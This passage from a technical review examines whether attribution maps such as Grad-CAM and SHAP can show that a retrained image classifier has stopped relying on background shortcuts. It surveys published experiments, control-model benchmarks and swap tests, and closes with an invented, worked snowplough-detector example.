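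| False alarm, ideal map | Map of a normal network on an image with the signal, and the ideal map | The map marks a signal that the network ignores |

These are the ranges across the four methods.

| Measure | Signal | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Unknown signal | Tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
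| Unknown signal | Blur | 0.24–0.64 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.71 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.47–0.51 | 0.33–0.58 | 0.47–0.73 |
| False alarm, ideal map | Tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

For networks that relied on the tag, the attribution maps generally marked it when it was in the image. Results for the stripes were similar, but the maps did much worse on blur. One appendix table gives far higher values for blur on hand X-rays (0.49 to 0.92) under a differently named measure, and the paper doesn't reconcile these values with its other blur results.

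The maps also marked the tag when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for networks that relied on the tag (0.71). Someone who saw only a normal network's map could easily have concluded that the network used the tag.

The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation produced fairly similar maps for networks that relied on the signal and for normal ones, but the similarity was at most 0.42 with the other three methods, so those maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown signal. That seems right in practice, because users rarely have a normal network to compare with, and an unusual map of an X-ray without a tag wouldn't lead them to suspect a tag.

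Searching for the signal automatically didn't help much either. An algorithm that divided the images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals, and told the other group nothing.

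Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw either the training images that most influenced a prediction or results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept defined by example images. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Relying network, no warning | Relying network, warning |
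|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to clearly reject the network that relied on the tag. SmoothGrad lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt. After a warning, only TCAV led them to reject the network, and TCAV can test for a tag only if someone has already thought of it.

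In the wolf and husky experiment, explanations helped more students notice that the classifier might be using snow. But the snow was plainly visible in the pictures, and the researchers asked the students how they thought the classifier told the animals apart. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that these explanations can confirm reliance on a visible signal if the user already suspects it.

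One recommendation is to make the map for an image that contains the suspected signal, and for the class that the signal indicates. The class matters because some maps omit negative evidence. In the tank example, the image shows a tank under a clear sky. The tank adds 1.73 to the "tank" score and the sky subtracts 2.94. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so its map for "tank" would put all the attribution on the tank. The foreground score would be 1, the maximum, even though the sky determines the answer. The map for "empty" would put all the attribution on the sky. Comparing maps for the correct class before and after retraining is still useful, but on images like this one the shortcut may appear only in the map for the wrong class.

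### How a shortcut can stay off the map

*Lost in Context* (2024) gives an example where the attribution falls on a sofa while the surroundings, a lakeside or coast, influence the prediction. The paper presents this as a reason to study how context affects attribution methods.

One possible cause of a wrong verdict is that a cell of a Grad-CAM map contains information from far outside its own square. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the cells of a network's last layer draw on overlapping neighbourhoods. A 3 by 3 convolution combines each position with its direct neighbours. A second one extends the window to 5 by 5 pixels, and the window grows faster whenever the network reduces the resolution. In ResNet-50, each cell of the final grid has a window more than 400 pixels wide, while the image is 224 pixels wide. A cell over a bird can therefore respond to the lake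 around it, although pixels near the middle of the window usually matter most.

Suppose a feature responds to birds, but more strongly when water is nearby. In the cell over a gull, its value is 3 in front of a lake and 1 in front of a forest. If the feature is zero everywhere else, the map for the lake picture puts all the attribution on the gull, even though two thirds of that attribution depends on the lake. Smaller cells wouldn't solve this, because the gull's cell would still contain information about the water.

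Some methods also produce sharp outlines of objects regardless of what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output. This left the networks unable to classify images, so a map of the evidence they used should have changed completely. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, while maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed with the weights.

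Guided backpropagation may have done so well at finding known tags in the 2022 experiments because it mostly traces visible structure. It had the highest value in all but one of the comparisons across methods, including those where a high value is bad. A method that mostly traces visible structure will mark a tag whether or not the network uses it, and will outline a bird both before and after retraining.

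*Feature salience* (2026) makes the related argument that explanations depend on a feature's salience rather than its usefulness for the task. It tests this with lightness and with watermarks, whose attribution it measures with the same ratio as Nauen and colleagues' foreground focus. If salience drives the maps, a classifier that relies on the lake could still get a high foreground focus when the bird is conspicuous.

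Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately train a model to produce misleading maps.

### A sky that corrects for the light

The opposite error, where the map makes a sound classifier look suspicious, can occur when the background helps the classifier interpret the object. Suppose an object's brightness is the sum of its own signal, which depends on the label, and the illumination, which is unrelated to the label. The sky shows only the illumination, so the classifier can subtract the sky's brightness from the object's to recover the signal.

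An object with signal 1 under illumination 3 has a brightness of 4, and so does an object with signal 0 under illumination 4. The classifier can't tell them apart by brightness alone, but it can if it subtracts the sky's brightness, since 4 − 3 = 1 and 4 − 4 = 0. The best classifier therefore uses the sky, even though the sky alone doesn't help predict the label.

For the first picture, integrated gradients with a black baseline would attribute 4 to the object and −3 to the sky. In absolute values, the sky would get 3/7 of the attribution, or 43%. Under illumination 100, the contributions would be 101 and −100, and the sky would get almost half. Someone could mistake the sky's share for evidence of a background shortcut.

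The same light reaches the object and the sky, so the two cues aren't independent. The earlier argument that an ideal classifier ignores a background unrelated to the label therefore doesn't apply here.

Statisticians call a variable like the sky a suppressor. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) defines a suppressor as a variable that has no statistical association with the target but helps a model remove unwanted variation from other variables. It gives the same example of parts of a photograph's background that show the general lighting.

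One test of how suppressors affect attribution maps used 64 by 64 pixel images of simple shapes with added noise. The shapes alone determined the labels. In one version, the noise at each pixel was independent of the noise at other pixels. In the other, the noise was smoothed, so the noise around a shape resembled the noise on top of it. A classifier could then use the surrounding pixels to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it.

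Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods, partly by measuring the share of attribution that fell on the pixels that mattered for the label. In most cases the maps were worse with smoothed noise, especially when the shapes appeared in random positions and orientations. In that setting, a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the classifier marked the important pixels better than nearly all the methods. Networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different maps.

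Clark and colleagues count any attribution to a suppressor as an error, because they want a map to show which features are related to the label. For someone who wants to know what the classifier uses, the attribution to the sky is correct. The classifier subtracts the sky, so its answer would change if someone replaced the sky with a brighter one and left the object alone. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the classifier has learned a link between the sky and the label. Clark and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof by Wilming and others that many popular methods can give a suppressor arbitrarily high importance, even in a linear example with two variables.

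Training on more varied lighting could increase this kind of attribution. This is an inference from the example, with no experiment behind it. Suppose the sky is an imperfect guide to the light on the object, with a random error of variance $\tau^2$, and the illumination in the training images has variance $\sigma^2$. If both follow a normal distribution, the best linear classifier subtracts the sky's brightness multiplied by

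$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

With $\tau^2=1$, increasing the lighting variance from 0.25 to 4 raises this weight from 0.2 to 0.8. If the object's brightness is 4 and the sky's is 3, the sky's contribution changes from −0.6 to −2.4, and its share of the absolute attribution rises from 13% to 38%. The map therefore looks worse, even though the retrained classifier handles changes in light better.

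Pasting cut-out objects onto new backgrounds has the opposite effect. The object keeps the light of its old scene, so the new sky is unrelated to the light on the object, and the best weight for the sky is zero. The attribution then moves to the object, but the classifier also loses a way to correct for the light in real photographs.

### Background attribution in accurate classifiers

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test with traffic signs in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They rendered German road signs in 140 surroundings, half urban and half natural, and made six datasets, each with 82 types of sign and 41,000 training images. In three datasets, each sign appeared in its most probable surroundings, such as nature for a wildlife warning and a town for a warning about children. In the other three, the surroundings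 were random. Within each group of three, the datasets differed in how much the camera angle varied.

They trained ResNet-50 and two sizes of a newer network, ConvNeXt, on every dataset. They then used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP to make attribution maps for 16,400 test images with signs in their usual surroundings, and measured the share of positive attribution inside the sign's exact outline. Kernel SHAP, like LIME, estimates each region's contribution by hiding combinations of regions. The next table gives the results for networks trained on frontal views.

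| Network | Training surroundings | On the sign, Kernel SHAP | On the sign, Grad-CAM | Accuracy, usual surroundings | Accuracy, random surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Random | 65.9% | 54.7% | 99.88% | 99.83% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Usual | 63.3% | 58.7% | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Random | 63.7% | 81.5% | 99.85% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Usual | 61.9% | 68.7% | 99.86% | 99.75% |
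| ResNet-50 | Random | 74.2% | 91.9% | 99.81% | 99.77% |
| ResNet-50 | Usual | 73.1% | 90.4% | 99.83% | 99.74% |

Training with random surroundings moved attribution towards the sign in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM, across all three degrees of camera variation. The maps were therefore sensitive to the change in the training data, though with Kernel SHAP, attribution to the sign never rose by more than 2.6 percentage points.

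The absolute values were much less informative. ConvNeXt-Small trained with random surroundings had no link between sign and background to learn, and it correctly labelled 99.83% of the signs in random surroundings. Yet Kernel SHAP placed a third of the positive attribution outside the sign. With Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt-Small looked far more dependent on the background than ResNet-50, although ConvNeXt-Small was slightly more accurate in both kinds of surroundings.

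Sielemann and colleagues suggest that the networks use the background to recognise a sign's shape, because an outline is visible only where the sign contrasts with the background. To test this, they trained networks on signs of a single shape, where the outline no longer helps. The share of attribution on the sign rose by 2.7 to 8.0 points, more than it did when the surroundings were randomised, using the same attribution method. These networks also had only 25 types of sign to distinguish instead of 82, so the uniform shape may not explain the whole increase.

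The attribution squares were 32 pixels wide, so some of the attribution outside a sign could come from squares that straddle its edge. But with smaller squares, the share of attribution on the sign fell instead of rising. Triangular signs had the lowest share and rectangular signs the highest at every resolution. This may be because the share isn't corrected for sign size, and a triangle fills less of the image than a rectangle of the same width and height.

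Networks trained with the usual surroundings were consistently more accurate on signs in those surroundings, though by only a few hundredths of a point. Sielemann and colleagues therefore argue that background attribution is not in itself a defect, and that whether it is desirable depends on where people will use the classifier. Their task was so easy that the shortcut barely reduced accuracy even in random surroundings. On harder images, the same amount of background attribution could accompany a much larger loss of accuracy.

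### Information about the object in background patches

A vision transformer mixes information between patches, so by the last layer the representation of an empty patch of sky may contain much of the information the network has extracted about a bird elsewhere in the image.

When *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* covered the object, the activation of the background in transformers fell by 52.4 to 53.4 points, although the background pixels hadn't changed. The paper suggests that the background patches had reflected the object as part of the overall context. It also notes that standard classifiers have no "background" class, so the network has to express even an empty region in terms of the object classes. Discarding low-confidence values removes some of these artefacts, but some background patches remain confidently active.

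Attention maps have a similar problem. Darcet et al. (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that large transformers store information about the whole image in a few patches from uninformative areas, such as plain sky. These patches have unusually large internal values and attract a lot of attention, so they appear as bright spots in the map. When the researchers added a few tokens that belong to no part of the image, called registers, the network stored the information there instead and the bright spots in the background disappeared.

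High attention on an empty patch of sky may not mean that the network is using the sky, since the network can store information about the bird there. Covering that patch in the original image is a better test because it removes the sky's information but still lets the network store information about the bird elsewhere.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that more careful calculation can't solve some of these problems. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. With a linear method, the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each model. The theorem also assumes that the possible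 models form a rich enough class, as neural networks do.

Under these assumptions, attributions can fail to show how a model behaves when a feature changes slightly from its current value. Any test based on the attributions alone does no better than random guessing on some models.

Suppose two models each take one input, the brightness of the sky, and both give a score of 0 when the sky is black and 2 at its brightness in a photograph. A complete method must attribute 2 to the sky for both models, whatever their scores do in between. Suppose also that at the photograph's brightness, the first model's score is still rising, while the second's has reached 3 and is now falling. Making the sky slightly brighter would increase the first score and decrease the second, even though their attributions are identical.

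The theorem concerns what can happen across a rich class of models. It doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for every trained network, and it doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. For example, one can test whether a brighter sky changes the label by brightening the sky in the image and running the classifier again.

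### Maps as training targets

Several methods use attribution maps during training. One is Chang and colleagues' map penalty, which improved the maps on Waterbirds but did not always improve accuracy. Such a penalty can reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, but the map is then no longer an independent check.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned seven transformers in this way. They used three images from each of 500 ImageNet classes, with a mask for each object. With relevance map $R$, mask $m$ and $N$ pixels, the penalties for the background and the foreground are

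$$L_{\text{bg}}=\frac1N\sum_i\big(R_i(1-m_i)\big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{fg}}=\frac1N\sum_i\big(R_i m_i-1\big)^2$$

The background penalty pushes relevance outside the object towards 0, and the foreground penalty pushes relevance on the object towards 1. A third term, $L_{\text{class}}$, rewards confidence in the label that the network already predicts, to keep its predictions from deteriorating. The total is

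$$0.8\,(2L_{\text{bg}}+0.3L_{\text{fg}})+0.2\,L_{\text{class}}$$

After retraining, the average overlap between the maps and the objects' outlines rose from 56.2% to 64.9%. This shows that the training achieved its aim, but a network could also satisfy the background penalty if its map showed no relevance anywhere in the image. Chefer and colleagues tested removing some of the loss terms, and the table shows accuracy for one of their transformers, ViT-B. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and ObjectNet shows objects with controlled changes of background, rotation and viewpoint.

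| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5% | 16.0% | 35.1% |
| All three terms | 80.3% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| Without the confidence term | 77.8% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Background penalty only | 66.0% | 18.0% | 32.1% |

The best evidence that the complete method does more than improve the maps is its accuracy on new kinds of photographs, which is measured without using maps. Averaged over the seven transformers, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and fell by 0.8 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The gain on ObjectNet was almost the same for classes that were absent from the fine-tuning images. However, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet also contain difficulties other than unusual backgrounds.

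In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022) isolated the background more directly. They put a square, triangle or circle in the background of each training image to indicate its class. On 201 dog photographs, an ordinary network trained on these images labelled 192 correctly with the right shape, 89 with no shape, and 10 with a shape that indicated the wrong class.

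Their own method, ISNet, penalises background attribution in maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs. On dogs, faces and chest X-rays, ISNet's results didn't fall when the shapes disappeared or became misleading. Only one other method passed all these tests, and it separated the object from the background before classifying it.

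Bassi and colleagues also trained networks with penalties on other maps, including Grad-CAM and plain gradients. Those networks still lost accuracy when the shapes changed, so penalising background attribution in one kind of map doesn't guarantee that the network stops using the background.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) had reached a similar conclusion in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They studied several ways of using masks to train networks to ignore distracting features, mainly in medical images. The methods could improve accuracy on data that differed from the training data, but the size of the improvement was not strongly related to how far the maps moved towards the marked region. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image. The blur in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments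 and differences in overall brightness are also hard to locate on a map.

Checking the retrained network with a different attribution method is a partial remedy. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) trains networks with one attribution method and also evaluates them with others. The improvement appeared with the other methods too, but the paper notes that agreement between a map and a mask doesn't prove what the network relies on. It also compares its method with training that uses the same masks only to change the images, such as by placing objects on random backgrounds as in Mixed-Rand. It reports that access to the masks doesn't fully account for its overall gains, so penalising the map may provide some benefit beyond background replacement.

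## Which checks together show that the shortcut is gone?

Attribution maps can miss a shortcut that is present or suggest one that is absent, so anyone judging a retrained classifier by its maps should first test the attribution method on control models, whose reliance on the background is already known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses the standard this test needs, which is that a correct map shows what influences the model's prediction, even if that is a shortcut.

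### Control models

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built BAM, a set of images and control models. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each combination. They then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

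Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the object model resembles a classifier retrained on varied backgrounds. The scene model relies on the background by design. Yang and Kim confirmed this by removing the objects and the scenes in turn. Without the objects, the object model did no better than chance and the scene model lost no accuracy. Greying out the scenes reversed the results. If an attribution method gives both models the same map, it can't show whether retraining worked.

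BAM has three measures, all based on the average attribution per pixel in the object's region.

| Measure | What it compares | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Model contrast | Attribution to the object in the object model and in the scene model | A large difference |
| Input dependence | In the scene model, attribution to a pasted object and to the piece of scene it covers | The object gets less, in as many images as possible |
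| Input independence | Attribution to a region before and after adding a dog altered so that it barely affects the output | A change of less than 10% |

Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. Plain gradients did well on the second and third but showed little contrast between the models. TCAV, which scores whole concepts, had the highest contrast, but the other two measures don't apply to it. On the third measure, most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients gave much more attribution to the altered dog in over 80% of the images.

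Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, with dogs in every picture of one scene class for the first, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. As more classes had dogs, Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed the decline in the dogs' effect on accuracy, while guided backpropagation outlined the dog for every network. These tests only detect too much attribution to unimportant features, and a method that passes them may still fail on natural photographs.

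A newer paper, *Feature salience*, gives less reason for confidence in attribution maps. It compares networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the label. Networks trained on the second set stayed at 0.89. Yet the maps were nearly the same, so comparing them before and after removing this shortcut would have shown almost no change. Across five attribution methods, which included integrated gradients but not Grad-CAM, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in attribution to that area. Whether the watermark had indicated the label in training explained at most 3%.

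Researchers can also train control models on data in which only the object indicates the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) used six kinds of geometric shape placed on pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All classes shared the same range of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds were new. The networks were about 99% accurate, so the researchers counted any attribution to the background as an error. This is a reasonable approximation, though a network may still need the area around a shape to detect its outline, as with the traffic signs.

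They also tested automatic scores for map quality, including Average Drop, a common score that measures how much confidence the network loses when only the parts of an image highlighted by the map are kept. A meaningless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real maps, so a good Average Drop doesn't replace a test on control models.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides 130 recognition models deliberately made to rely on features such as background context, with a setting that controls how strongly they do so. To check a particular classifier, it's safer to train controls with the same type of network on similar pictures, because a method may work on one network and fail on another.

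### Noise on the object or the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared maps with behaviour across many networks. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with a mask for each object. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured accuracy in both cases, $a_{\text{fg}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$. With $\bar a$ as the average of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

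$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. It divides the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible for their average. A network with 60% accuracy under object noise and 80% under background noise scores 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. One with 90% and 96% scores 0.06/0.14, or 0.43. The second network scores higher despite its smaller gap because an average of 93% allows a gap of at most 14 points.

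ResNets trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training) had the lowest scores, far below ordinary ResNets. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easier to fool. These ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy on plain grey backgrounds, which supports the finding. But noise doesn't suggest a different class the way a new scene can, so a low score shows that a network is sensitive to the background but doesn't show that a shortcut is the cause.

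The maps did not show these differences. On average, Grad-CAM maps overlapped with objects to a similar degree across models, and those of adversarially trained ResNets even aligned well with objects. The maps and the sensitivity measurements agreed better about classes. Ships and birds had low foreground sensitivity in many models, and the maps that focused least on the object highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. Moayeri and colleagues used only Grad-CAM, so another attribution method might have ranked the models better.

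Researchers still use noise in this way. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trained a vision-language model with a reward for maps that matched the relevant regions, then tested the model's behaviour separately. The retrained model lost more accuracy than the original when noise was added to the foreground, and less when it was added to the background.

### Why behaviour decides

A swap test changes the background and measures the effect on the output, while an attribution map only estimates that effect. If their results conflict on whether the classifier uses the background, the swap test should take precedence, as long as the editing hasn't damaged the object. The map is still useful for finding what to change next, such as the water behind the ships.

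Bilodeau and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, also tested how well attributions identify the pixels that affect a network's output. On three image datasets, all five methods they tried were close to random guessing. They then analysed a direct test, which tries $n$ random values of a feature and checks whether the output changes. It never flags a model that ignores the feature, and it detects a sensitive one with probability

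$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\delta$ is the range of values to try, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, and $L$ limits how fast the output can change. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials give a probability of 92%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten pixels together require roughly 20,000 trials for a probability above 90%.

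A swap test can prove that a classifier depends on the background, but not that it never does, because nobody can try every possible background. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* finds that a network can remain sensitive to other background changes even when a swap moves the probability of the correct class by less than 0.02. Combining several kinds of change is therefore better. Dependence on the background may also be harmless, as when the classifier uses the sky to correct for the light.

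The maps and the swap test can agree or disagree in four ways.

| Attribution moved to the object | Swaps no longer reduce accuracy | Likeliest explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The classifier has stopped using the tested backgrounds | Try new kinds of background, and look for misleading clues on the object |
| Yes | No | The map hides background information, or pasting damages the object | Make the map for the wrong class, and swap backgrounds within a class |
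| No | Yes | The map follows conspicuous shapes, or the background helps interpret the object | Try the method on control models, and change the lighting |
| No | No | The training images still link background and label | Count the backgrounds for each label, and inspect the masks |

ForAug's ResNet-50 fits the second row because its maps improved but its sensitivity to random backgrounds hardly changed. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) reports a related case, in which the model learned to mask out the background but lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary network on unmasked images with new backgrounds. It did better only when the mask was applied. Object removal on Waterbirds fits the third row because it helped with mismatched birds but left the maps almost unchanged.

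### A worked test of a snowplough detector

In this invented example, a road authority wants a classifier that tells snowploughs from other trucks. In its training photographs, 95% of the ploughs are in snow and 95% of the other trucks are on dry roads. A team retrains the classifier with background replacement and sets two conditions in advance. The lower end of the 95% interval for accuracy must be above 85% in every group, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds must be below 3 percentage points.

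The team first tests its attribution methods on two control networks, one trained to name the vehicle and one to name the scene, using pictures in which the two are unrelated. Grad-CAM gives average foreground scores of 0.58 for the vehicle network and 0.07 for the scene network. Integrated gradients gives 0.31 and 0.27, so the team doesn't use it.

For the swap test, the team cuts out 400 vehicles, half of them ploughs, and pastes each onto a snowy road and a dry road. None of these backgrounds appeared in retraining. The original classifier was right for 93% of vehicles on their usual kind of road and 61% on the other kind. The retrained one gets 91% and 90%. Nine vehicles are right only on the usual kind and five only on the other, a difference of 4/400, or 1.0 point. If $b$ and $c$ are these two counts and $n$ is the number of vehicles, the 95% interval is

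$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which gives −0.8 to 2.8 points, just within the limit. With different vehicles on each kind of road, the margin would have been about 4 points instead of 1.8. (The background gap would be half the difference, because half of all randomly chosen roads would be of the usual kind.) In tunnels, on quays and in deserts, which were also absent from retraining, the classifier is right 89% of the time.

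Next, the team covers each vehicle with a rectangle and fills it in from the surroundings. The original classifier labelled 88% of the empty snowy scenes "snowplough" and 9% of the dry ones. For the retrained classifier, the figures are 34% and 31%, so its answers no longer depend much on whether the scene is snowy. It has to choose one of the two labels, so calling an empty scene "snowplough" isn't an error in itself.

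The team also has 200 real photographs, 50 in each group. The table shows the number of correct answers, with 95% intervals from Wilson's formula, which is still usable when accuracy is close to 100%.

| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughs in snow | 48 of 50 (87–99%) | 47 of 50 (84–98%) |
| Ploughs on dry roads | 24 of 50 (35–61%) | 45 of 50 (79–96%) |
| Other trucks in snow | 29 of 50 (44–71%) | 46 of 50 (81–97%) |
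| Other trucks on dry roads | 47 of 50 (84–98%) | 47 of 50 (84–98%) |

Fifty photographs per group are enough to show the large improvement in the middle two groups, but none of the four groups meets the 85% condition. Meeting it would take at least 48 correct answers in a group, which a classifier with a true accuracy of 92% would reach only about 23% of the time. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) also used samples of this size, running each robot model 50 times per background and reporting 95% intervals.

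On the same 200 photographs, the average foreground score for the correct class rises from 0.21 to 0.55. The score rises in 171 of the photographs, and the 95% interval for the average increase is 0.30 to 0.38. Every result looks like a success, except those for the small groups.

The team then searches for a replacement shortcut by ranking parts of the vehicle by their average attribution. Snow stuck to the bodywork ranks above the plough blade. When the team paints over this snow in 200 plough images, the classifier changes its label for 58 of them. Painting over a patch of bare metal of the same size changes only seven labels, so damage from the editing can't explain most of the effect.

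The earlier tests missed this because the snow on the vehicle is part of the cut-out. It moves with the vehicle when the background changes, and any attribution to it raises the foreground score. The real photographs missed it too, because the ploughs on dry roads were returning to the depot with snow still on them, while the other trucks in snow had just left a heated garage and had no snow on them.

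New photographs confirm the problem. The classifier recognises 31 of 50 clean ploughs in summer (48–74%) and 33 of 50 other trucks with snow on them (52–78%). Here 50 photographs of each kind are enough to reject the classifier, because both intervals lie below 85%.

The team retrains again, this time also adding snow to vehicles and removing it at the same rate for both labels. It repeats every test, because removing one shortcut can strengthen another, and it takes new photographs, because the old ones have influenced its decisions. The new photographs form eight groups of 200, one for each combination of vehicle, road and snow on the bodywork. In the worst group, the classifier gets 184 right, or 92% (87–95%). In a new swap test with 400 vehicles, the unusual kind of road lowers accuracy by 0.25 percentage points (−1.6 to 2.1). These results meet both conditions, so the team accepts the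 classifier for use in daylight. It has no night photographs, so it leaves night use for a separate test.
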